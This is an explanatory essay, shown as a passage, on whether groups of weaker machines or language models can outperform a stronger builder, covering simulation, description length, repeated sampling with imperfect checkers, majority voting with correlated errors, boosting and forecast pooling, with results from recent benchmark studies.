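A simpler argument needs no assumptions about truth. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that a single computing machine can imitate any other if it has a description of the other machine. Von Neumann remarked in his lecture that it can even imitate a machine twice its size and complexity. A builder that is a general-purpose computer and has the designs of all its offspring can therefore imitate the whole group. It runs the first member for one step, then the second, and so on, passes on any messages, and starts again. Given enough time and memory, it will reach every answer that the group reaches.

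Simulating the group is different from the retries discussed earlier. A builder that keeps retrying a problem in its usual way might never solve it, while the group solves it with a method the builder never tries. A builder that simulates the group uses the group's method, so it solves the problem too.

Simulation can be very slow, however. If a thousand machines work for an hour, a builder as fast as one of them needs at least a thousand hours, or about 42 days, to simulate them. If the builder takes ten steps to imitate each step of another machine, it needs nearly 14 months. It also has to keep track of what every member is doing, which could take close to a thousand times the memory of a single member. Turing's machine can always do this because it has unlimited tape, but a real builder with a fixed memory might not be able to run the simulation at all.

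The group can also gain information that the builder doesn't have. A thousand probes that land on a thousand asteroids will find out things that the builder couldn't have predicted by simulating their designs. The builder also can't do the physical work of a thousand bricklayers by simulating them. So if the builder knows its offspring's designs, the group can exceed it only by being faster, having more resources (including bodies in more places), or learning from outside.

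These exceptions cover most of what anyone would fear from such a group. The argument also proves too much. A builder could simulate a child vastly stronger than itself, and by this standard even that child would not exceed it. Given several million years, a person could work out a chess program's moves by hand from a printout of its code, but few people would conclude that the person plays chess as well as the program.

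### How much information do a thousand copies contain?

The last argument uses the length of descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a full description of the object. This is one way to make Morosoph's "complexity" precise, and Kabamba and colleagues similarly express their threshold as a minimum length of description.

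To describe n identical machines, it is enough to describe one and add "make n of these". This gives

K(n copies) ≤ K(one) + K(n) + c,

where c is a constant that covers the instruction to repeat and does not depend on the machine or on n. The number n adds very little. Any number up to a million fits in 20 binary digits, or bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

Suppose the shortest description of a builder is 9 million bits long, and that of each offspring is 8 million. Describing a million identical offspring then takes roughly 8 million bits plus a few dozen and the constant, so the group's description is still about a million bits shorter than the builder's. If "complexity" meant the number of parts instead, the group would be a million times as complex as one member and would easily exceed the builder. Morosoph's rule allows either reading, but a group like this can exceed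 its builder only under the second.

Offspring that differ from one another are harder to judge, because their descriptions can add up. Ten unrelated designs of 8 million bits each could need 80 million bits together. But a builder that works in a fixed way, with no outside input, can't produce that much new information. A description of the builder and its instructions, plus the command "run this builder and stop after the tenth machine", describes everything it makes. The group's description is therefore longer than the builder's by at most a constant and the few bits that give the stopping point. This is a stricter version of von Neumann's observation that more complex products need longer instructions.

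Outside input and randomness both remove the limit. A builder that tosses a coin 80 million times and stores the results in its offspring has almost certainly given them more information than it had. The results would be useless, which shows that description length is a poor measure of ability. Conversely, a million identical robots can move a million times as many bricks as one robot, but their description is only about a sentence longer.

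### Which measures close the loophole

Groups can't get around these proofs on measures that ignore the time and resources a task takes. A group can at best tie with its builder on generation rank, and it can't exceed its builder in what a machine could compute with unlimited time and memory. It also can't exceed its builder on Alexander's ordinals if the builder knows the group's code and knows that the group is truthful. The same limit applies to description length if the group's members are identical, or if the builder is deterministic and receives no outside input.

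The proofs don't rule out a group exceeding its builder on measures that involve a deadline, a budget or a physical task, such as problems solved in an hour, bricks moved in a day or places guarded at once. Nor do they rule it out on measures of what a machine has learned about the world. A designer could formally exclude the possibility by defining "level" as description length, but the builder could still make a million copies of a slightly simpler machine and have them finish in an hour what would take the builder years.

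The proofs don't rule out a group of weaker machines beating its builder in practice, nor do they show that any particular group will. A deadline helps the group only if its members can benefit from working in parallel. In the simplest case, each member attempts the whole problem separately and one success is enough, so they don't need to cooperate.

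## Can many attempts by a weak model beat one attempt by a strong one?

A language model usually gives different answers when it receives the same problem twice. For each token it writes, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. One unusual choice early on can lead to a different method and result. Drawing many answers to one problem this way is called repeated sampling. Having n identical offspring each try once is equivalent to having one of them try n times, so experiments on repeated sampling show what the simplest kind of group can do.

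Someone still has to choose an answer. In best-of-n, the procedure is:

1. The model writes n answers, without seeing any of the others as it writes.
2. A checker examines each answer. It may be a set of software tests, a proof checker or another model.
3. The system submits an answer that the checker accepts, or the one it scores highest, and discards the rest.

The group therefore needs at least one right answer and a checker that can find it.

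### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the builder succeeds 80 per cent of the time and each offspring only 10 per cent, 15 attempts by the offspring give a 79.4 per cent chance of at least one success, and 16 give 81.5 per cent. With a perfect checker, 16 weak attempts are therefore more likely to succeed than one attempt by the builder. Offspring that succeed 1 per cent of the time need 161 attempts, and those that succeed 0.1 per cent of the time need 1,609. Offspring that are ten times less likely to succeed need about ten times as many attempts, and the falling-level rule does not prevent them from making that many.

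This calculation is for a single problem, but a benchmark score is an average over many. A model that scores 10 per cent on a hundred problems might have a 10 per cent chance of solving each one, or it might solve the same ten every time and never the other ninety. Sixteen attempts per problem would raise the score to about 81 per cent in the first case and leave it at 10 per cent in the second.

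The second model gains nothing because p is zero on the other ninety problems, and 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is zero for any n. In practice, p is rarely exactly zero. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that gives every text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. But p can be too small to matter. A model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a 1 in 10²⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular 50-token answer.

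Brown and colleagues found both small and negligible probabilities of success in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. The eight Pythia models solved none with 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because their training data contained less code. Ten thousand failures on a problem don't prove that p is zero, but they would be unlikely if p were above about 0.0003.

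### 250 attempts at fixing software

The best-known result in *Large Language Monkeys* comes from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software. The model has to edit the code so that it passes the project's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined the stronger models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43 per cent.

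The gain was large, but much smaller than the formula would give if every problem were equally hard. If p had been 15.9 per cent on every problem, five attempts would have solved about 58 per cent. Five attempts actually solved 29.6 per cent, and 250 solved 56 per cent. Five attempts still beat one attempt by GPT-4o (24.0 per cent) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.7 per cent) when all three models used the same supporting software.

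To estimate results like these, researchers usually draw N answers, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the N include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k).

Here "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k answers from N. If one of ten answers is right, a random five of them will include it half of the time. Putting p = 1/10 into the earlier formula gives only 41 per cent, and that shortcut is too low on average.

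The 56 per cent figure depends on an unusually good checker. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests, which are the same tests that decide the score. A programmer fixing a new bug seldom has a complete set of tests for the fix. The benchmark's tests were also unreliable on 11.3 per cent of the problems, where they could give different results for the same code, although leaving those problems out made little difference to the findings.

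Brown and colleagues also tried problems that have no automatic checker. They gave the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions. It produced at least one right answer to 82.9 per cent of them in 100 attempts and to 98.4 per cent in 10,000. But the system had to pick one answer to submit. To choose it, the researchers tried majority voting and a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the method that improved most raised the share of problems for which the system submitted a right answer from 40.5 to only 41.4 per cent.

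### When the checker accepts wrong answers

A simple model shows how much a checker's mistakes matter. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that it accepts. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The answer is right and the checker accepts it, with probability p.
- The answer is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
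- The checker rejects the answer, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), and the model tries again.

A rejection changes nothing about the next attempt. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but they don't make the accepted answer any more likely to be right.

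| Share of wrong answers accepted (f) | Accepted answer is right, if p = 10% | Accepted answer is right, if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 69% | 17% |

If p is 10 per cent and the checker accepts one wrong answer in 20, the group can't reach the builder's 80 per cent, however many offspring it has. If the checker accepts only one in 100, the group passes the builder after 18 attempts, two more than with a perfect checker. To match the builder, the group needs a checker that accepts no more than about one wrong answer in 36. If p is 1 per cent, the limit is about one in 400, so weaker offspring need a much better checker as well as more attempts.

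Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. It causes delay, and it also lowers the ceiling if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. With p at 10 per cent and f at 1 per cent, a checker that rejected half of the right answers would lower the ceiling from 92 to 85 per cent.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports the general idea that a checker's error rates predict what repeated sampling will achieve. Its experiments paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as checkers, and let each solver try up to ten times until the checker accepted an answer. A prediction based on a single round of checking tracked the actual improvement well, and more closely with ten attempts than with three.

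In practice, f varies from problem to problem. If a set of tests doesn't include an empty list, every program whose only fault is mishandling empty lists will pass. For such a problem, f may be close to 1 even if its average across problems is low.

### Weak models fool the checker more often

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this ceiling to challenge the hope that weak models could catch up with strong ones through repeated sampling. They studied two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written many additional tests. They used the original tests as the checker and the additional ones to see whether an accepted program worked.

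Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

For many of the weaker models, a program that had passed the original tests was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so those models couldn't match GPT-4o with any number of attempts. Llama 3.1 8B is one example. Stroebl and colleagues classify 58 per cent of the HumanEval tasks as easy for this model, with an 87 per cent chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13 per cent chance. The original tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. By the formula above, an accepted program is right 96 per cent of the time on easy tasks but only 37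 per cent on hard ones. Even unlimited attempts would raise the model's overall accuracy only from about 56 per cent to about 72 per cent.

This also explains why it can be best to stop early. The model solves most easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues considered a case where submitting a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. For all four models they tested this way, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, even when computation was free.

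The argument is sound, but it applies only when the checker accepts some wrong answers and the stronger model scores above the ceiling those errors create. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof, so the first condition doesn't hold. Using Lean, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct proved more statements with repeated attempts than GPT-4o did with one. Stroebl and colleagues studied only short programs checked by human-written tests, so their results don't show how low the ceiling would be for other work. They suspect that tests written by a model could widen the gap.

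### One billion parameters against 405 billion

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared a smaller model given extra computation for each answer with a model about 14 times larger without it. The extra computation helped most reliably on easy questions. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider gap in size, using Meta's Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 405 billion parameters.

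They used best-of-n and methods that check an answer while the model is still writing it. In beam search, for example, the model writes several possible next steps, a reward model scores them, and the search continues only from the best ones. The results below cover MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and AIME24, a much harder set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
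|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, many attempts or search | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| 1 billion parameters, larger budget (N = 512) | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, many attempts or search | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| 405 billion parameters, one answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |

The smallest model scored only 26.0 per cent on MATH-500 with one answer per problem, so 72.2 per cent is a large improvement. But it beat the largest model by just four problems out of 500, and on AIME24 it solved three problems while the largest model solved seven. The evidence is stronger for the model with 3 billion parameters, which beat the largest model by 21 problems on MATH-500 and, more narrowly, by nine problems to seven on AIME24.

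The small models also had help from other models. The reward models that Liu and colleagues tested had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. One came from a specialist mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, which scores 79.8 per cent on MATH-500 by itself. The smallest Llama model often failed to mark its final answer in the expected way, so the researchers used a model with 32 billion parameters to extract it. That model scores 82.4 per cent on MATH-500 with one attempt, more than the Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Extracting an answer is clerical work, so it probably added little mathematical ability. But a reward model's scores determine which reasoning is kept, and its quality mattered a great deal. With some reward models, step-by-step search did worse than a majority vote.

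The experiment shows that a tiny model with a good checker can beat one answer from a huge model. It provides less evidence about a group in which every member, including the checker, is weaker than the builder.

### Can weak models do the checking?

In an experiment in *Variation in Verification* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters answered 181 mathematics problems and GPT-4o checked the answers. The pair did exactly as well as GPT-4o did when it answered the problems itself. This saved money, because GPT-4o used 193 tokens per problem for checking, compared with 483 for answering. But the pair did not beat GPT-4o, even with GPT-4o as the checker.

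*Blind Spots* (2026) tested checkers separately from solvers. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made 32 attempts at each of a set of tasks on a computer's command line, and several models then tried to pick out a successful attempt. The results measure a checker by how much of the possible gain it recovers:

(success with this checker − success with a random pick) / (success with a perfect checker − success with a random pick).

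Tmax-9B, another small model, recovered 31 per cent of the gain on one benchmark and 45 per cent on another. Small models in general recovered less than the larger GLM-5.2 from the same attempts. They could often do the tasks, but were much worse at identifying when they had succeeded.

Weaker models do better at checking mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four openly available models with two frontier models on human-graded proofs. The smaller models were up to about 10 per cent less accurate, and up to about 25 per cent less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With better instructions, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the frontier models. Weaker models may therefore check poorly partly because of the instructions they receive, though this result covers only competition-level problems.

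A specially trained checker can help too. *SWE-World* (2026) reports tests of a 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems screened by people. The model solved 55.0 per cent with one attempt, and 68.2 per cent with eight attempts and a checker trained to predict the results of software tests. With two older checkers, eight attempts from the same model reached only 59.4 and 59.6 per cent, so most of the benefit of the extra attempts depended on the choice of checker.

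With a good enough checker, the main limit is whether any of the attempts is right. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0 per cent of the same benchmark with one attempt. The score rose to 76.4 per cent with eight attempts and models that judged the answers singly, then compared them in pairs. A perfect checker would have added only another 2.6 percentage points, for a score of 79.0 per cent, because none of the eight attempts was right for 89 per cent of the problems that the system still missed. Going much further would have taken more attempts, more varied ones, or a better model.

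### Twenty-nine candidates and three judges

The clearest recent case of a system beating all the models inside it comes from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. In early February 2026, a system by the independent researcher Johan Land scored 72.9 per cent on puzzles he had not seen, in a test that the ARC Prize organisation ran.

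*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that collects up to 29 candidate answers to a puzzle, 21 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts receive the puzzle as text and some as a picture, while others must write a program that solves it. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates and their reasoning, then gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. The two answer grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

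By itself, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent. Land's abstract gives 54.0 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but his table lists that score for a system by another developer, Poetiq, that has the model refine its answers. A preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a variant that spends more computation on each problem, scored 45.1 per cent. Land's system scored 72.9 per cent, also beating GPT-5.2 Pro, a slightly stronger model that it did not use, which scored 54.2 per cent.

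This comes closer to testing the loophole than the experiments in which a stronger model did the checking, because the judges were no stronger than the best of the solvers. But the outside model was only 1.3 points better than GPT-5.2, and it had its usual two guesses rather than 29 candidates to choose from. Land's system also cost $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $15.72 for GPT-5.2 Pro and $1.90 for GPT-5.2.

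Land's detailed records come from a separate run on 120 public puzzles, which he had also used to tune the system. At least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 test grids, and the system solved 128. The judges missed right answers in 17 cases, often because the examples fitted more than one rule. In another case, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one was right, but the judges still included the right answer in their choices. For one grid, no candidate was right, but a judge combined parts of several to produce the correct answer.

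Presenting the puzzles in different forms helped with some that one kind of attempt seemed unable to solve. On one puzzle, seven of the ten attempts that used pictures succeeded, compared with one of the eight that used text and none of the 11 that used programs. On another, only programs worked. A model's chance of success therefore depends partly on how the problem is presented, and changing the form can sometimes help when more repetition would not. Still, all 29 candidates failed on 21 grids.

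The system lost its lead within days, when an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Land had expected something like this. He suggested that his method would also improve with stronger models inside it, but that its advantage over the best of them would probably shrink.

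## Can pooling the answers of weaker models beat the best model?

Johan Land's puzzle-solving system needed judges to choose among its candidate answers, but models' answers can also be combined without a judge, by voting or averaging. Voting suits choices, such as yes or no, and averaging suits numbers, such as the probability of an event. These methods are useful when nobody can yet tell a right answer from a wrong one, as with a forecast, but they work only if the models' mistakes tend to cancel out.

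### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. His theorem covers a question with one right answer and one wrong answer, where each voter independently picks the right one with probability p. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches 100 per cent.

Suppose a builder is right 80 per cent of the time and each of its five offspring is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

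10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

(There are 10 ways to choose which three are right and 5 ways to choose which four are right.) The group is therefore right 83.7 per cent of the time and beats its builder. Three offspring would reach only 78.4 per cent, while 21 would reach 97.4 per cent.

When each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If five independent voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 32 per cent of the time. Voting fails on any question that most of the members get wrong, whereas best-of-n with a perfect checker needs only one right answer.

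With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to get more votes than any other. Voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time can still do well as a group if their mistakes are scattered over many different wrong answers, but they do badly if most of them make the same mistake.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann applied majority voting to hardware in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). In the simplest version, three machines do the same calculation, and a voting part outputs whichever answer at least two of them give. If each machine is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

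3e² − 2e³.

If three machines are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If the part that takes the vote also fails, giving the opposite answer 1 per cent of the time, the overall error rises to 3.7 per cent. Further rounds of voting can reduce this only to about 1 per cent, because the last voting part adds its own failures. If voting parts fail more than one time in six, the right answer is gradually lost however many rounds there are.

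Von Neumann got past this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires and each part with many copies. The answer is then the value that most of the wires carry, so it doesn't depend on any single part. If the parts fail rarely enough, a large enough bundle can make the whole machine as reliable as anyone wants. The limit is less of a problem for a group of AI systems, because even a very weak machine can count votes almost perfectly. The failures must also be independent, which is harder to achieve.

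### When the voters share their errors

Suppose that with probability c, all the voters give the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise they vote independently, as before. In this model, c is also the correlation between any two voters' results, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

With an unlimited number of voters, the majority is always right when they vote independently and right 70 per cent of the time when they share an answer. Its accuracy therefore cannot pass

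0.7c + (1 − c) = 1 − 0.3c.

| Correlation (c) | 5 voters | 21 voters | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 80.3% | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.8% | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| 0.75 | 73.4% | 76.8% | 77.5% |

If c exceeds two thirds, the group cannot reach the builder's 80 per cent, however many members vote. A group of five exceeds 80 per cent only if c is below about 0.27.

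*Odds Law* (2026) proves the limit for other patterns of shared error. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the share of questions that a typical member is more likely to get wrong than right. If correlation never pushes the members' accuracy below one half on any question, it only slows the majority's progress towards 100 per cent accuracy.

This is a problem for offspring of one builder, because they are likely to share its errors. The builder designs them and may also choose what they learn from. In the worst case, every offspring is wrong on the 20 per cent of questions that the builder misses. Even if they vote independently on the rest, their majority can at best equal the builder's 80 per cent. A group can beat its builder by voting only if it is right on some questions that the builder gets wrong.

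### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used results from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. The models agreed 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 per cent and 13 per cent of the time, respectively.

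Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Two Llama models, one of which was probably developed from a close relative of the other, chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A machine that builds better models therefore raises the average accuracy of the group but may also make its members more alike.

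Some of this agreement may come from the benchmarks rather than the models. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, two models that give the true answer will appear to share a mistake. A few questions also have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others. Both effects would be strongest for accurate models, which make few ordinary mistakes.

For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When one model voted several times on the same item, its votes were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00. A majority of three such votes was hardly better than a single vote. Votes from openly available models of different families had an average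 correlation of about 0.6.

These correlations are between hidden scores rather than the votes themselves. Li and Hai assume that each voter's score is partly its own and partly common to the whole group, and that the voter is right if the score falls on the correct side of a cutoff. If each voter is right with probability p and the scores have correlation ρ, the accuracy of an unlimited majority is

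Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With p at 70 per cent and ρ at 0.6, the limit is about 75 per cent. It falls below 80 per cent once ρ passes about 0.39. So if this model is right, a group of typical language models that are each right 70 per cent of the time couldn't catch an 80 per cent builder by majority vote. The formula assumes that all the members are equally good and equally correlated, however, and the measured correlations varied widely from pair to pair.

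The two studies differ on how much it matters that models belong to the same family. Li and Hai found no clear link between being in the same family and sharing errors on bad items, after allowing for the models' ability and the type of task. A builder that makes several different designs may therefore still gain from pooling their answers, though a thousand copies of one design would probably vote almost identically.

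Giving the copies different instructions may not help much. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to do this in competition mathematics, for example by telling one voter to start with small cases and another to work backwards. The idea was to make their errors less alike, but it didn't improve the results. The paper also uses a standard formula for the effective number of voters,

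n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the actual number and r is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent votes. At 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. These figures describe how steady the vote is, and they don't by themselves determine how accurate it can become.

The formula also shows how a large family can distort a vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a family whose members nearly always agree supplies about one vote's worth of information but gets one vote per member. One remedy is for each family to vote internally and then cast a single vote. This helps when a group mixes families of different sizes, but not when the whole group is one family, as machines built by the same machine may be.

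### Other ways to count votes

A simple majority vote counts every model's answer equally, even when some models are much more accurate than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 per cent right, and the worst got 57.7 per cent. Whoever pools the answers can give the better models more weight if they know how accurate each has been on similar questions.

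The organiser can also change how many votes a decision needs. A company that loses more by approving a faulty program than by rejecting a good one can require more than a simple majority for approval. Li and Hai set the required number of votes based on the loss from each type of error and the measured correlations. This reduced the expected loss by 15.7 per cent compared with a majority vote. About four fifths of the reduction came from considering the losses and the rest from the correlations.

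### Boosting

Another approach is to train the members so that they make different mistakes. The computer scientist Robert Schapire showed how in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990). He proved that a "weak learner", a training method that produces models only slightly better than a coin toss at yes-or-no questions, can be turned into one whose models are almost always right. Methods that do this are called boosting.

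His construction works as follows:

1. Train a first model on ordinary examples.
2. Choose a new set of examples, half of which the first model gets wrong, and train a second model on them.
3. Train a third model only on examples where the first two disagree.
4. Take a majority vote of the three.

If each of the three models is wrong on at most a fraction e of the examples drawn for it, their majority vote is wrong on at most 3e² − 2e³ of ordinary examples. The same formula applies to three independent machines, although these models are not independent. If e is 30 per cent, the majority is right at least 78.4 per cent of the time. Treating the group of three as a single model and repeating the process gives a group of nine that is right at least 88 per cent of the time, well above a builder that is right 80 per cent of the time.

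The proof assumes that the training method does better than chance on every selection of examples, including one made up of the earlier models' mistakes. If no weaker machine can beat chance on certain questions, those questions will come to dominate the later selections, and boosting will stall.

Boosting also needs examples with known answers. If the answers come from the world, such as records of past weather, the group can learn things its builder doesn't know. If the builder supplies the answers, the training will tend to pass on the builder's mistakes. This also tends to happen when a builder trains students to imitate its answers and then pools their votes.

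Boosting shows that weak members can form a strong group if they are designed to correct one another. Most experiments with language models instead look for useful combinations of models that companies have already trained separately.

### Averages and disagreement

For numerical answers, an exact identity shows when averaging helps. Suppose several forecasters each estimate the same quantity. Then

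squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − their disagreement,

where disagreement is the mean squared distance between each member's estimate and the average.

Suppose two forecasters give an event a 90 per cent and a 50 per cent chance, and it happens. Their errors are 0.1 and 0.5, so their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. Their average forecast is 70 per cent, and each is 0.2 away from it, so their disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance from the average, is 0.04. The average forecast is off by 0.3, so its squared error is 0.09, which equals the forecasters' mean squared error minus their disagreement (0.13 − 0.04).

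Unlike Condorcet's theorem, the identity does not assume independence. An average's error is never larger than the mean error of its members. In the example, though, the average is much worse than the better forecaster. A group can beat a stronger builder only if the disagreement among its members is larger than the gap between their mean error and the builder's error.

Weaker models may have to disagree a lot for their average forecast to beat the best model. Suppose a builder has a mean squared error of 0.16 and two models it built each have 0.18. Their average beats the builder only if their disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance of their forecasts from that average, exceeds 0.02. Their forecasts must therefore typically differ by more than 28 percentage points.

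Language models often make similar forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. By the formula for effective numbers, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many frontier models make highly correlated forecasts. The best combinations used models that were accurate but different from one another. Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less like those of the other leading models.

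### Pairs of weaker forecasters

Unlike those studies, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) excluded the strongest model from the group, so it is one of the most direct tests of whether weaker models can beat a stronger one without a checker.

The questions came from ForecastBench and concerned events that had not yet happened when the models made their forecasts. Each forecast is a probability, and its Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

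Not every model had answered the same questions, so Peng and colleagues sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 members, each with over 1,000 questions in common. They split each group's shared questions at random into a training half and a test half. The model that scored best on the test half was the one to beat, and every pair of the remaining models was a candidate, for a total of 1,121 pairs.

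Learned linear pooling was the most successful way to combine a pair. It multiplies each forecast by a weight and adds the results, using the weights that scored best on the training half. Learned log-odds pooling does something similar after converting the probabilities to log-odds, a scale that runs from minus infinity to plus infinity with 50 per cent at zero.

| Method | Groups where some pair matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that matched or beat it |
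|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pooling | 11 of 16 | 315 of 1,121 (28%) |
| Learned log-odds pooling | 8 of 16 | 84 of 1,121 (7%) |
| Simple average | 8 of 16 | 70 of 1,121 (6%) |

In all 16 groups, at least one linearly pooled pair came within 5 per cent of the strongest model's score. Larger pools did not consistently help. The number of groups with a successful combination rose from 11 with pairs to 12 with three models, then fell back to 11 with four or five, even though larger pools offer many more combinations to choose from. The largest group has 136 eligible pairs and 6,188 eligible sets of five.

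### How much does choosing the best pair flatter the result?

A successful pair existed in 11 of the 16 groups, but this doesn't show that anybody could have identified it beforehand. Each group had between 15 and 136 candidate pairs, and Peng and colleagues picked the best one by its score on the test questions. Some pairs would probably win by luck. Their results don't show how a pair chosen on the training half would have done. A pair picked at random from all 1,121 would have matched or beaten the strongest model only 28 per cent of the time.

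The groups also share many members (GPT-4.1 is in 11 of the 16), so the results are not 16 independent confirmations. The random split was by individual subquestion, so parts of the same compound question could fall in both halves.

The model to beat was also chosen by its test score, so luck can raise its score too. A stricter version of the experiment, which required at least 4,000 shared questions, helps separate these effects. It produced nine groups, three of which had only three members. Each of those three had just one eligible pair, so nobody could choose a lucky one, and the pair beat the strongest model in all three. In one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Choosing lucky pairs therefore can't explain the whole result.

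Linear pooling may also improve scores by lowering the forecasts, because its weights don't have to add up to one. In the three groups with a single pair, they add up to about 0.73, so if both models gave an event a 60 per cent chance, the pool would give it only 44 per cent. If the models overestimate how often events happen, lowering each model's forecast would improve its score even if it weren't combined with another model's.

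In one group of finance questions, the gain came entirely from correcting one model's forecasts. The best "pair" gave one member a weight of zero and multiplied the other's forecasts by 0.54. After that correction, the remaining model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a Brier score of 0.201, much better than the 0.247 of the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus.

The main experiment shows the same pattern. In the five groups that Peng and colleagues single out as giving pairs the largest advantage, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In one of these groups, 27 of the 28 pairs beat the strongest model under linear pooling, but only two did under log-odds pooling. Log-odds pooling can pull forecasts towards 50 per cent but can't push them all towards zero, so the difference suggests that the models in this group overestimated the probability of yes.

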